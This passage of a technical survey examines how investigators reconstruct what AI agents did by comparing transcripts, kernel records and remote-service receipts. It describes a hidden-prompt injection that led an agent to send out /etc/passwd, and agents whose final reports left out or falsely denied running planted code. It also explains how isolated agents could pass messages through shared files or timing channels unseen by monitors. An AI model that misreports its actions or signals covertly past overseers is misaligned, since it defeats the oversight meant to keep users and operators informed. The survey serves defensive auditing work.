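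| 10:00:06.20 | | Python reads the credentials file |
| 10:00:10.50 | | Python writes `summary.csv` |
| 10:00:11.00 | | Python sends 48 kilobytes to a remote address |
| 10:00:11.40 | | A backup program reads `notes.txt` |
| 10:00:12.30 | Tool result, "wrote summary.csv" | |
| 10:00:14.10 | Final message: the report is ready and the tests passed | |
| 10:30:00.00 | | A scheduled job reads `summary.csv` |

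The investigator next has to decide which process the shell call started. ExecWeave, the system that Wong and Chen built, does this with a cautious rule. It searches from the time of the call until three seconds have passed, the call's result arrives or the agent issues another command, whichever comes first. It collects every process that started in that window and has a compatible program name or arguments. Then it applies this rule:

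```
match(call) = p       if p is the only compatible process
match(call) = none    otherwise
```

Only one process fits here, so the program would link the call to it. If two sub-agents had issued that command at exactly the same time, each call would have two candidate processes, and the program would link neither call. In tests on synthetic event streams, a version that always chose the nearest candidate made false links when a call had several candidates.

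Even when a call has only one candidate process, that process can be the wrong one. When Wong and Chen left the real process out of the record and kept a similar one, the program linked the call to the similar one. It therefore labels every such link as inferred and non-causal. A much simpler rule that compared only program paths did equally well in these tests, so they are not evidence that the fuller rule is more accurate.

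After the match, everything that the Python process and its descendants did is attributed to the shell call. To find unlogged actions, the investigator must also check whether the trace contains each action or at least gives a reader good reason to expect it. Without this check, the read of the credentials file would be treated as explained, because it came from the same process as the rest. The printed line accounts for the write to `summary.csv`, but nothing in the transcript accounts for the credentials file or the remote request.

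### What the leftovers can mean

Under the stricter test, most of the kernel record is left over, along with one claim from the transcript. Each item has a likely explanation and something that could confirm it:

| Leftover | Likely explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Python reads its standard library | Routine background activity | See whether an empty Python script causes the same reads |
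| Backup program reads `notes.txt` | Routine background activity | Look for any process or file that links it to the agent |
| Python reads the credentials file | Missing instrumentation, or an action the agent did not disclose | Read `build.py`, its libraries and the agent's earlier messages |
| Python contacts a remote address | Missing instrumentation, or an action the agent did not disclose | The same, plus the remote service's log |
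| Scheduled job reads `summary.csv` | Missing instrumentation in the job | Find out who created the job and when |
| The agent's claim that the tests passed | A logged action that never happened | Look for a test program, and check whether the recorder lost events |

The comparison cannot distinguish missing instrumentation from an undisclosed action, because both leave the same gap in the agent's trace. The two cases differ in what the agent knew. If the agent wrote `build.py` and put the path of the credentials file in it, the transcript contains that path in an earlier tool call, and the agent's failure to mention the file in its final message needs an explanation. If a library opened the file and the agent had never read the library's code, the agent had nothing to disclose.

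The scheduled job is not a descendant of the agent, so matching by process would attribute it to the backup program. A tracker such as Agent-Warden, which follows markers through files, could connect the job to the agent.

An action that appears only in the trace is harder to judge, because it can have several innocent explanations. The shell runs some commands, such as `cd`, without starting a program. A gateway may have refused the call. The tool may run on another company's servers. In the example, `build.py` might have run the tests inside its own process. If so, the kernel record should at least contain reads of the test files.

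The recorder may also have missed a process that did run. ExecWeave's portable recorder takes a snapshot of the running processes at intervals, and Wong and Chen measured how often it missed a short one. They started child processes of known length 30 times at each setting:

| Typical life of the process | Interval between snapshots | Times recorded |
|---|---|---|
| 16 milliseconds | 20 milliseconds | 18 of 30 |
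| 16 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 0 of 30 |
| 61 milliseconds | 100 milliseconds | 21 of 30 |
| 263 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 13 of 30 |
| 513 milliseconds | 500 milliseconds | 30 of 30 |

Many of the commands that agents run most, such as listing a directory, finish within a few milliseconds, so snapshots can miss them. An investigator who relied on snapshots could wrongly conclude that an agent had invented these commands. A recorder that uses kernel hooks avoids this problem, though it can still lose events when its buffer fills. In Wong and Chen's three test workloads, which started many processes and handled many files, the portable, snapshot-based recorder increased running time by 62% to 409%.

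Event 6, the change to the customer record, is on neither list. Comparing two lists can only reveal events that appear on at least one of them, so estimating what is missing from both requires other methods.

### AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does much of this matching automatically, without changes to the agent's software. The system uses eBPF to collect two streams of data.

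One stream contains the prompts the agent sends to its model and the responses it receives. AgentSight attaches uprobes to two functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, `SSL_write` and `SSL_read`, and copies each prompt just before encryption and each response just after decryption. Responses often arrive in small pieces, so a program outside the kernel reassembles them. The result resembles an application trace, but it does not depend on what the harness's developers chose to log.

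The other stream consists of kernel events. AgentSight tracks process creation to build a tree of the agent's descendants and attaches kprobes to system calls that open files, start programs and make network connections. A filter in the kernel discards events from any process outside the tree.

The matching program then looks for three connections between a model response and a later event. It checks whether the process descends from the agent, whether the event came within a short window after the response (100 to 500 milliseconds), and whether the two share text, such as a file name, a web address or a command. Applied to the example, with the model's response arriving at 10:00:05.00, the three checks would probably give these results:

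| Event | Descends from the agent | Within 500 milliseconds | Shares text with the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Python process starts | Yes | Yes, after 40 milliseconds | Yes, `build.py` |
| 3. Library reads credentials | Yes | No, after 1.2 seconds | No |
| 4. Script writes `summary.csv` | Yes | No, after 5.5 seconds | Only if the response named the file |
| 5. Script sends a request | Yes | No, after 6 seconds | Only if the response named the address |
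| 7. Scheduled job reads the file | No | No | The filter has already discarded it |

The process start is easy to match. The credentials read most needs an explanation, but its only connection is that the process responsible descends from the agent. That is enough when the agent runs one command at a time. If several commands run at once, an investigator would have to follow the process tree down from each command to find the responsible one. Zheng and colleagues describe the links their program produces as definitive, but they do not explain how it weighs the three checks when they disagree. Wong and Chen's tests give reason to doubt that the links are definitive, at least those that rest mainly on timing.

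After matching, AgentSight sends the combined record to a second language model, with instructions to act as a security analyst. That model returns a written assessment and a confidence score.

AgentSight slows an agent only slightly. Zheng and colleagues timed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on three tasks, three times each with and without AgentSight. AgentSight added 3.4% to the running time when the agent studied a code repository, 4.9% when it wrote code and 0.4% when it compiled a project, for an average of 2.9%. Bao and colleagues later ran AgentSight on similar tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and measured increases of 4.5%, 2.5% and 1.7%, which also average 2.9%. The figures for individual tasks differ between the two studies, as one would expect from so few runs of an agent that works differently each time.

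The evidence that AgentSight finds problems comes from three case studies. In one, the researchers asked an agent to download and build a C program. The project's instructions sent the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt, which got it to read `/etc/passwd`, a file that lists the machine's user accounts, and send it to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which covered the attack from when the agent visited the web page to when it sent the file. The second model gave the incident a high attack score because the agent's actions did not fit the task.

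In another case, an agent kept calling a search tool with the same wrong arguments, and the second model identified the loop. The last case involved six coding agents working on one project. The record still had 3,153 events after merging, and it showed that agents were delaying each other by locking files.

Cutting 521 events to 37 saves an investigator a lot of reading, but Zheng and colleagues do not report how many of the merges were correct, so the reduction does not measure accuracy. They also give no detection rate, and one detected attack is not enough to estimate it. An estimate would require many attacks, to count the misses, and many harmless runs, to count the false alarms.

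They also make a much broader claim, that with kernel-level monitoring "no system action from process creation to file I/O goes unobserved". AgentSight's own filter contradicts this, since it discards everything outside the agent's process tree, including the scheduled job in event 7. Even within the tree, the claim is too strong:

- Memory-mapped files and `io_uring` operations are blind spots for Agent-Warden, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge, and AgentSight's design has no evident remedy for either.
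- AgentSight attaches to system calls, so it is probably exposed to the race in which a program changes a file name after the recorder has read it.
- Its buffers can overflow. The in-kernel filter makes this less likely, but Zheng and colleagues report no test of event loss, and Gandhi and colleagues found heavy losses in other audit systems.
- An agent that encrypts its traffic with a library AgentSight is not attached to would leave the model's side of the record empty.

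A more defensible claim is that AgentSight records the ordinary file, process and network operations of an agent's descendant processes, as long as its buffers don't overflow.

### Carrying an identifier from one layer to the other

This matching is necessary because the trace and the kernel record share no identifier. Researchers tried to supply one long before AI agents existed. In their 2009 work on layered provenance, Muniswamy-Reddy and colleagues considered letting each layer keep its own record and joining the records afterwards by object name. They rejected this because an object often has different names in different layers, or no name in some of them. For example, a scientist's "data set" may be several hundred files, and a browser session is not a file.

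Their interface instead keeps provenance and data together for both reads and writes. When an application reads a file through it, the kernel returns the contents along with a permanent number for the file and its exact version. The application can then include these identifiers in the provenance it passes back with its own output. Pasquier and colleagues later gave CamFlow a similar interface, which attaches an application's account to a particular version of a file or other kernel object.

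In one of the 2009 examples, a user downloads a malicious program. A browser can record which page the program came from, but it can't track the file once somebody renames or copies it. The kernel can keep tracking the file but has no record of the page. The interface keeps the page's address attached to the file.

The kernel also records its own link between the application and the file, whatever the application discloses. This would be valuable for agents, because there would be an independent record of the same write even if the harness's account were incomplete or false. The whole system increased running time by 1% to 23% on a local disk.

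The greater burden was on developers' time. Adapting a small text-only browser was manageable, but in Firefox the code that handles page visits is far from the code that writes files, and developers had to rework much of both to connect them.

*OmegaLog* (Hassan, Noureddine et al., 2020) uses the logs that programs already write, so the applications don't have to be changed. The paper gives the example of an online shop whose customer data has leaked, where no single log is enough to trace the attacker. The database's log contains the malicious query but not who sent it. The web server's log doesn't contain the query, because the attacker put it in the body of the request. The kernel record connects the database to the web server and the web server to the outside world, but it doesn't show which of thousands of requests was the attacker's.

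OmegaLog combines them in three stages:

1. Before a program runs, OmegaLog analyses its compiled code to find the log messages it can write and the orders in which they can appear.
2. While the program runs, a kernel module intercepts each message as the program writes it. The module adds the process number, thread number and time, and puts the message in the same file as the kernel's own events.
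3. During an investigation, OmegaLog uses the expected order of messages to work out where one request ends and the next begins. It then attaches each message to the right part of the provenance graph.

In the shop example, the investigator can follow the malicious query back through a single web request to the attacker's address. The third stage also divides long-running processes into units, as BEEP does, but without training runs. OmegaLog slowed programs by 4% on average.

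It depends on programs writing useful logs, and some do not. Of 79 long-running Linux applications that Hassan and colleagues examined, 15 logged nothing meaningful about the events they handled. None of the four PDF readers logged opening a file. The code analysis also works only on programs compiled from C or C++, which excludes the many agent harnesses written in Python or JavaScript.

The second stage could still work for an agent. When a harness adds a tool call to its session file, it makes a `write` system call, so a kernel recorder can capture which process wrote the entry and when. The investigator could then match each entry across the two records without aligning clocks. If the recorder also copied the entry, later edits to the session file would not affect the copy. But the copy of a false entry would also be false. Hassan and colleagues assume that application logs are accurate,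 which is reasonable for a web server but much less so for a program whose actions are under investigation.

Two papers return to shared identifiers for AI systems. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) notes that Linux does not correlate these records automatically, so the platform that runs an agent must pass stable identifiers into its tool processes and their logs. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes ModelShield, which detects malicious machine-learning models and attaches such identifiers to events inside the kernel. Code in the application stores an identifier for the current operation in a table that it shares with an eBPF program. When the application makes a monitored system call, the eBPF program looks up the current thread in the table and adds the identifier to the event. ModelShield also records the creation of threads and child processes, so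 it can attribute their system calls to the operation that started them.

With such a stamp, the investigator could match event 3 to event 1 without a time window, because the read of the credentials file would carry the shell call's identifier no matter how long the script had been running. But the stamp's reliability depends on the code that sets it. A harness that handles several tool calls on one thread would have to update the table every time it switched between them, and one missed update would assign an action to the wrong call.

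AgentLoupe's labels come from the model traffic, so they do not depend on the harness. Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight could not have linked either of their two staged attacks to its source. Even without its process-tree filter, AgentSight would have missed the link in the `cron` attack, because the hour's delay is far longer than its matching window. This argument follows from AgentSight's design, but Bao and colleagues did not run the two systems side by side on the attacks. The labels account for most of AgentLoupe's overhead. With them switched off, it added 0 to 3.1% to completion time, instead of up to 8%.

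### Final reports, transcripts and an outside monitor

Most users of an agent read its final message, not a trace or a kernel record. In *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments*, Yang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely that message, the full transcript and an independent record agree.

The researchers used module shadowing, which exploits a weakness in how Python loads modules (reusable files of code). Python often searches the working folder before its own library, so a file called `xml.py` in that folder can load in place of Python's real `xml` module. They planted such a file in each agent's workspace. It ran harmless, untrusted code that wrote a marker file to disk, then passed on everything in the real module so that the agent's work would continue normally. The agent's instructions were a single sentence about an unrelated data-processing task.

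Fifteen models each did the task six times, for 90 trials. In half the trials, the planted file replaced a module that the agent's code would usually import by name. In the other half, it replaced one that another library would load. The platform logged all of the agent's text, commands and output. A separate monitor outside the agent's environment recorded every file created, changed, renamed or deleted in the workspace and at the marker's location. The untrusted code counted as having run only when the file record and the command history both confirmed it.

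It ran in 62 of the 90 trials, or 69%. The rate was 51% when the agent's code would normally import the module by name and 87% when another library would load it. In 45 of those 62 trials, it ran again at a later step. GPT-6 Astra was the only model that avoided it in all six of its trials.

For those 62 trials, the different sources contained very different amounts of evidence:

| Source | Evidence in the 62 trials |
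|---|---|
| Final report | 49 did not mention the problem, 10 mentioned it without denying that the code had run, and 3 denied it |
| Full transcript | 46 contained some sign that the agent had noticed a risk, and 28 of these identified the shadowing |
| Marker file at the end | Still in place in 52, deleted in 6 and overwritten in 4 |
| File monitor and command history together | Confirmed that the code had run in all 62, by definition |

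The three denials were false, since the monitor had recorded the code running 2, 6 and 19 times in those trials. A user who had only the final report would have been misled in these three trials and left uninformed in 49 others.

Agents showed some awareness of the problem in 46 transcripts but mentioned it in only 13 final reports, so in at least 33 trials the agent wrote about the risk while working and then left it out of its report. Under the matching procedure, these were undisclosed actions but not unlogged ones, and anyone who read the full transcript could have found the warning. These cases do not prove that the agents meant to hide anything. An agent may have thought the planted file irrelevant to the task, or deleted the marker to tidy up.

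In the other 16 trials, the transcript contained no sign that the agent had noticed. It did include the command that loaded the planted file, but that command would have looked like ordinary data processing. The file monitor revealed that something unusual had happened, because it recorded a new file that nothing in the agent's text explained. Yang and colleagues caution that some models reveal less of their reasoning than others, so the agent may have noticed without saying so.

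The investigators had an advantage because they had planted the code themselves and knew which file to watch for. Someone investigating a real incident would have to pick the marker out of everything else the agent's programs had written. The trials also used one simple harness, with three attempts per model in each condition and no network access, and some agents may have realised that they were being tested. The 69% and the 49 silent reports are therefore rough guides to what agents do in ordinary use. The evidence that a final report can be wrong about what ran is much firmer, because a few clear cases are enough to show this.

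The file record needed correcting too. In one trial, checking only for the marker file would have wrongly indicated that the untrusted code had run, because there was a file in the marker's place. The command history showed that the agent had inspected the planted file, rewritten it, started Python from another folder, and then saved its own report where the marker would have been.

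## Actions that take effect on other machines

Neither the transcript nor the kernel record of the `build.py` run contains event 6, the change to the customer record. The kernel's entry for event 5 gives an address, a time and a size of 48 kilobytes. A request of that size could change one customer record or several hundred, and the entry would look the same.

If the harness had sent the request itself, through a tool, the transcript would contain the request's text and probably the service's reply. That is much better evidence, but it may not show whether the service rejected part of the request, held it for approval, or took further actions, such as emailing the customer. Only the service can record the old value, the new value and what followed.

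### Who holds which record

The same problem arises whenever an agent's work leaves the machine, but the amount of evidence left on the user's side varies a lot:

| Where the action happens | Record on the user's side | Record elsewhere | Lost if the other party keeps nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online service | Address and size, plus the request and reply if the harness sent it | The service's log of what changed | The old value, and independent evidence of the change |
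| Website the agent operates through a browser | Clicks, typed text and perhaps screenshots | The service's log of requests from the user's session | What each click changed |
| Tool on the model provider's servers | Encrypted traffic, and any results the provider returns | The provider's log of the tool's processes, files and connections | Almost everything except the results |
| Another organisation's agent | The message sent and the answer received | The other agent's transcript, tool calls and further delegations | Who caused a mistake |

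When an agent acts through a browser, both sides can keep careful logs that still don't identify the agent. An agent that clicks "Save" on a customer's page is often using a session that the user logged in to, so the service's log attributes the change to the user. Without the harness's log, nobody could distinguish the agent's changes from the user's own. Sweeney (2026), an engineer writing to a mailing list of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, asked how a chain of delegation should work when one step uses cookies, API keys or session tokens. These common ways of logging in don't usually identify an agent separately from its user.

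When a tool runs on a provider's servers, the customer depends most on someone else's account of what happened. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Anthropic signs its Claude models' reasoning so that, when a harness sends the text back, Anthropic's servers can check that Claude produced it. But outsiders cannot use the signature to verify where the text came from. A customer who doubted the provider's account of a tool run would need other evidence.

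Delegation can leave several parties blaming each other. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user's transcript might show a correct request and a wrong ticket, but it could not show whether the agency or the airline made the mistake.

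### Passing identifiers and identities along

Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and the service each keep their own records and pass shared identifiers with every request. Their design has four types of record, covering conversations, actions, delegations and changes in permission. Here is a simplified version of their sample action record, adapted to event 6:

```
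event_id          act-456
trace_id          trace-abc
parent_id         int-001
actor             agent-42
on_behalf_of      user-123
delegation_chain  user-123, agent-42
target            customer.service
operation         update_record
```

An auditor would collect the records marked `trace-abc` from all the parties, then use `parent_id` to find the user request behind the change. In the flight example, the auditor could also compare the delegation records at each step. If the user's agent passed on a price limit and the agency's agent left it out, the fault would probably lie with the agency.

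`build.py` would need code to pass these identifiers on, as it would for OpenTelemetry's trace identifiers. One option in the draft is to put the identifiers inside the access token that a program presents to log in. Any program that used the token would then pass them on, even if its author had not thought about logging. This would not work if `build.py` found an ordinary API key in the credentials file and used that instead.

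The service also needs a way to check who is calling. Kühlewind and Birkholz would give each agent a short-lived credential tied to a secret key, and would not let any party remove or reorder earlier names in the delegation chain. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), another proposal, would add a list of delegation steps to the token, each confirmed by the server that grants access. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) covers delegation between organisations, but so far sets out only the problem and the requirements.

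A verified chain can show that the user gave the agent authority, but not that the user wanted this particular change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that more cryptography cannot solve this problem. It suggests having a person approve important actions, or formally proving that an action falls within the original instruction.

An agent can sign its own actions too. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for agents in China. In this system, signatures link an action to an agent, and the agent to a person whose identity can stay hidden from the service. The paper acknowledges that if an agent causes harm through an unsigned action, investigators have to rely on conventional evidence.

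### Receipts from the receiving service

The value of a signature depends on who holds the key. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the agent's runtime signs a receipt for each tool call. The language model doesn't have the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a call that never happened, but whoever controls the runtime can.

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes that the service receiving the request should sign instead. His protocol, Sello, works like this:

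1. The agent calls the service with an access token that contains its owner's public encryption key.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, the outcome, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it, and sends it to a public append-only log.
5. The owner searches the log for receipts that match the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

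An attacker who controls the agent and its machine still cannot forge the service's signature. Receipts are also small and quick to make and check. Each takes up 467 bytes, and in tests on a laptop the service took about 0.45 milliseconds to make one and the owner about 0.28 milliseconds to check it. Figuera used a simulated log on the same machine, so these times exclude the delay in reaching a real log, although a service could send receipts in the background.

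For event 6, a receipt would be good evidence that the service reported a successful update at a certain time. It would not show the customer or the new value unless the service put them in an optional field. If the owner had the text of the request, they could hash it and check that it matched the receipt, but the transcript in the example run doesn't contain that text.

The owner may also receive only some of the valid receipts. If the log contains 20 matching receipts and its operator returns 10, all 10 will pass every check. Figuera suggests three remedies: the operator could sign a statement that the answer is complete, the owner could download the whole log and search it, or services could send each receipt to several independent logs. The current version of Sello does not guarantee completeness by any of these methods, and none of them would show that a service had not issued a receipt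 for an action.

Sello therefore falls short of the standard in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026), which calls for an entry for every action of a stated kind. Each entry must record which agent acted and the action's inputs, outputs and place in the sequence, so that nobody can later change these details undetected. Figuera's receipts could still expose some false claims. If an agent's trace includes a call to a participating service but no receipt exists, the owner has a reason to investigate.

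### Two Internet-Drafts and their status

Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the IETF. It is an individual submission with no formal standing. Internet-Drafts are not standards, and they expire after six months unless somebody updates or replaces them.

Its first version, *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions*, appeared in May 2026. The current version is dated 7 September 2026 and expires on 11 March 2027. It outlines future standards, with placeholder field names and a list of specifications still to be written.

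Kühlewind also requested an IETF session on the subject, titled *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, as a step towards a working group. The IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026. *Decision Records* (2026), a draft from August, nevertheless describes itself as preparation for the proposed group.

*An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026) specifies a record format in much more detail. SCITT is an IETF framework for registering signed statements in append-only logs. Unlike the drafts, it has been published, as RFC 9943. A capsule is a record of one agent action, usually made on the agent's side. Mih requires capsules for refused and failed actions as well as successful ones, because a log of successes alone cannot show that a safety check stopped anything.

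The most useful part for event 6 is the status of the action's effect:

| Status | What it would mean for the customer record |
|---|---|
| Planned | The agent intended to request the change but had not sent the request |
| Dispatched | The agent's side sent the request but did not observe a result |
| Confirmed | It received a reply and stored a hash of it |
| Failed | It attempted the change, and the software reported a failure |
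| Reverted | Somebody later undid the change |

If `build.py` crashed before reading the reply, the capsule could record only "dispatched". Mih warns that "confirmed" establishes what reply the agent's side received, not what happened in the outside world. If an attacker forged a "success" reply, an honest recorder would mark the change as confirmed even though it had never taken place.

Each capsule also includes a grade for the source reporting an effect. Direct observation by a gateway that the action passed through ranks above a report from the software that carried it out or the company hosting that software. A tool run on a model provider's servers would probably get the lower grade. Another field records whether the other party provided no evidence, acknowledged the request, or signed a substantive result. The basic check covers only whether the capsule refers to such evidence in the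 right form, so someone must verify the other party's signature separately.

The capsule draft is also an individual submission. Version 06, dated 24 November 2026, expires on 28 May 2027. It lists working implementations in four programming languages, all from Mih's company. Mih filed intellectual-property statements about the draft in July 2026, so other companies would need to check the terms before adopting it.

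*Binding Per-Action Authorization and Memory Provenance into Agent Action Capsules* (Rampalli, 2026) would extend the format with references to the permission for an action and to the source of the information that prompted it. Rampalli cautions that a reference proves nothing until somebody follows it and checks what is there. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a competing format. A service operator who wanted to cooperate would therefore have no agreed format to implement.

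### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is privacy, because the identifier that lets an auditor link records also lets others follow a user's activity from one service to the next. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service where nobody needs to link the records, or encrypting identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them. They also suggest keeping conversations out of public logs and registering only hashes.

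A hash can still reveal a field's value when the field has only a few possible values. If a customer's status can only be "active" or "closed", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches. *Selective Disclosure Profile for Agent Action Capsules* (Mih, 2026), a draft that expires on 21 December 2026, addresses this by adding a random value, called a salt, to each field before hashing it. The holder can later reveal one field and its salt to an auditor, who recalculates the hash to check the value, while the other fields stay hidden.

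The holder may hide the field the auditor most needs. Mih's main draft limits this risk by keeping the fields used in its own checks readable. It also warns that nobody can withdraw a capsule from a log, so personal data that gets in by mistake is "unfixable by design". Sello encrypts its receipts, but anyone reading the log can still see which service signed each one and which receipts share a token.

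The shared identifiers can also reveal confidential business information, such as roughly how large a job is, how it is organised and which other parties took part. An airline, for example, might learn which companies a booking agency works with. Kühlewind and Birkholz propose replacing the delegation chain with a meaningless code when a request leaves an organisation, so that only that organisation can link the code back to the chain. An auditor would then need help from that organisation, which might itself be under investigation, to identify the earlier parties.

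The hardest objection to answer is that services gain little by taking part. Figuera reports that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that they currently have no reason to. He suggests that regulators could require receipts, payment systems could refuse to pay services that don't issue them, or customers could pay more for services that do.

Payment rules seem the most promising of these, because they would apply directly to the service. Figuera also points to the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk AI systems to log automatically and the organisations that deploy them to keep logs for six months. But those duties apply to the agent's side, so they would not by themselves make an outside service sign anything.

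Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design cannot handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or operators who all collude. Many services keep logs for security and billing, so the change in event 6 may well be recorded somewhere. An investigator would have to ask the service for that log, and would usually have to trust that it was complete.

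## Side channels between agents

Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their shared identifiers for agents that openly pass work to each other. Operators also run agents that should stay isolated from each other, perhaps because they serve different customers or one checks the other's work. These agents may still exchange information through a side channel, a path the system's designers did not intend for communication. Some side channels leave clear evidence in a provenance graph, and others leave almost none.

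### The confinement problem

The confinement problem is how to stop a program from passing information to anyone except its caller. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who gives confidential data to a service, a program that somebody else owns. The customer can tell from wrong output that the service did its job badly, but will generally see no sign if it leaks the data to its owner.

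Lampson listed several ways a service could leak data. It could write to a file that its owner can read. It could encode the data in its bill, which the owner has to receive. It could also vary how heavily it used the computer, so that another program could detect the pattern from the machine's speed. Lampson called these storage, legitimate and covert channels, respectively. Millen's *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* explains that researchers now call both storage and timing channels "covert" and treat Lampson's legitimate channels as examples of information hiding.

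The US government's definitions appear in Gligor (1993), in *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems*. In a storage channel, one program changes something stored on the machine, directly or indirectly, and another program reads it. In a timing channel, one program changes how it uses a shared resource, such as the processor, and another notices the effect on its own response time. Gligor says there is no fundamental difference between the two in theory. The distinction is still useful for provenance, because graphs have nodes for stored objects but rarely for delays:

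| Channel | Example | What the graph contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | One agent writes a shared file and another reads it | A node with a writer and a reader | Whether the file carried a message |
| Timing | One agent's workload slows another's | Usually nothing that connects the two | The exchange itself |
| Hidden meaning in permitted text | A report has a second meaning for one reader | The report, its writer and its reader | The second meaning |

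### Searching for shared objects

An investigator can look for storage channels by searching the graph for objects that one agent wrote and another later read. For agents A and B, which should be isolated from each other, the query is:

```
report (A, object, B) if
    a process of A wrote the object at time t1, and
    a process of B read the object at time t2, and
    t1 < t2
```

The recorder must already have linked each process to its agent. Here is a small invented record to run the query on:

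| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | A downloads a library, `parser.whl`, and writes it to a shared package cache |
| 10:02 | B reads `settings.json` |
| 10:04 | B reads `parser.whl` from the cache |
| 10:05 | A writes `settings.json` |
| 10:07 | A writes `plan.txt` to a shared temporary folder |
| 10:09 | B reads `plan.txt` |

The query returns `parser.whl` and `plan.txt`. It leaves out `settings.json`, because B read that file before A changed it.

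The first result is a false alarm, because B needed the library and its package manager found the copy A had downloaded. The second result is worth investigating, although B may only have run a search that opened every file in the folder.

Ordinary caches can produce many of these false alarms. Suppose 20 agents share the package cache, one of them fills it with 300 files, and the other 19 each read all 300. The query returns 19 × 300 = 5,700 results. In each case data did pass from one agent to another, but probably none of it was a message.

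The operator could tell the query to ignore the cache, but would then miss any message that an agent left there. A safer filter compares each cached file's hash with that of the publisher's copy and drops the result only if the hashes match. Better still, a separate service could fill the cache and give the agents read-only access. Gligor describes a stronger measure, giving each party its own part of a shared resource. This removes some channels completely, but it can slow the system down and is not always possible.

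Information can also pass through an intermediary, which the simple query misses. CamQuery, which Pasquier and colleagues built, can track this flow with labels that spread through processes and files, much as Agent-Warden's markers do. In their example, CamQuery raises a warning when a "confidential" label reaches a network socket. An operator could similarly give each agent its own label and ask for a warning when one of B's processes picks up A's label.

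Labels are also fast enough to use while agents are running. An earlier system searched the data's full ancestry at every network transmission, which took at least 21 milliseconds on a fairly small graph and longer in proportion to the graph's size. Checking a label takes the same time however large the graph is. But labels make the cache problem worse, because once B has read the cached library, they can spread as widely as Agent-Warden's markers.

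Some storage channels don't involve a write followed by a read. Lampson describes systems that prevent anyone from changing a file while somebody else is reading it. On such a system, a program can reveal information just by having a file open. The graph may show that the file was opened, but the query would find nothing. Lampson's remedy is to let the reader continue with its own copy, so that the writer never learns the file was open. The query also fails where the kernel lacks a hook for one of the two events, or where the shared object is on a remote service.

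### A shared-object rule for AI agents

*Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu et al., 2026) applies a version of this query to AI agents on research computing clusters, where many users share the same storage. Its system, AEGIS, is separate from the Aegis gateway that Nian and colleagues tested. An eBPF recorder on each machine sends a signed summary of each agent's activity to a central program every second. If one agent writes to a path and another reads from it within a set time, the central program raises an alert. The time limit reduces alerts but causes the system to miss slower exchanges.

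Each agent also has a profile of what its task allows, including whether it may share data with other agents. This should prevent many false alarms, because agents that are meant to work together can have permission to do so. But somebody has to write the profile correctly, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS will not treat an action as a violation if the profile wrongly allows it.

The researchers ran a controlled test of AEGIS on four attacks, one of which used two agents. The first agent left sensitive data in a shared location, and the second collected it and sent it out through its connection to its language model. AEGIS detected all four attacks with the shared-path rule and three without it. A baseline that analysed each agent separately detected none. This is reasonable evidence that comparing agents can reveal attacks that analysing them separately misses. But the researchers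 designed both the attacks and the rules, and only one attack depended on the shared-path rule.

AEGIS raised no false alarms in six harmless workflows with a total of 42 actions, but with so small a sample the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 7%. Only one workflow, with eight actions, involved more than one agent. The test therefore provides very little evidence of how the rule would perform with a busy shared cache.

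### Delays and load

Two agents need only shared hardware to communicate through a timing channel. The provenance graph may show their processes doing ordinary work, with no path between them. A recorder could log when each process used the processor, but every process on a busy machine affects the speed of others, so adding edges for all these effects would link almost everything in the graph to everything else.

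Timing channels are also hard to remove. Gligor points out that they exist wherever programs share processors, memory or other hardware, however carefully the operating system is specified. Lecture slides from Purdue University summarise a 1975 reply to Lampson by Steven Lipner, who concluded that designers could close storage channels with little loss of efficiency but that closing timing channels would impose an unreasonable burden. Each program would need a virtual clock that depended only on its own activity, and Lipner doubted this was possible because users also have a sense of time from outside the system. An agent with internet access can consult many outside clocks.

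Designers have usually tried to slow these channels down instead. Millen describes one method that adds small random errors to the system's clock and another that makes every system call take longer. An early US government standard suggested treating 100 bits per second as a high rate, because many computer terminals then ran at about that speed. By the time Millen wrote, researchers knew of hardware channels that carried thousands of bits per second. Even a very slow channel can matter if the secret is short. At one bit per second, a 512-bit encryption key would leak in under nine minutes, much less time than many agent sessions last.

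It is unclear how often anyone uses such channels. Millen notes that they are difficult to exploit, since one program has to find and encode the data while another runs at the same time to receive it. His only evidence that a malicious party has tried is a one-word answer, "Yes", that Bob Morris gave at a workshop. The two-agent attack on AEGIS used a shared location, so it provides no evidence about timing channels between AI agents.

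If agents must not communicate, running them on separate machines is probably more useful than trying to detect delays. Separate machines do not share a processor or memory, although the agents may still affect each other through a common network or service.

### Hidden meaning in permitted text

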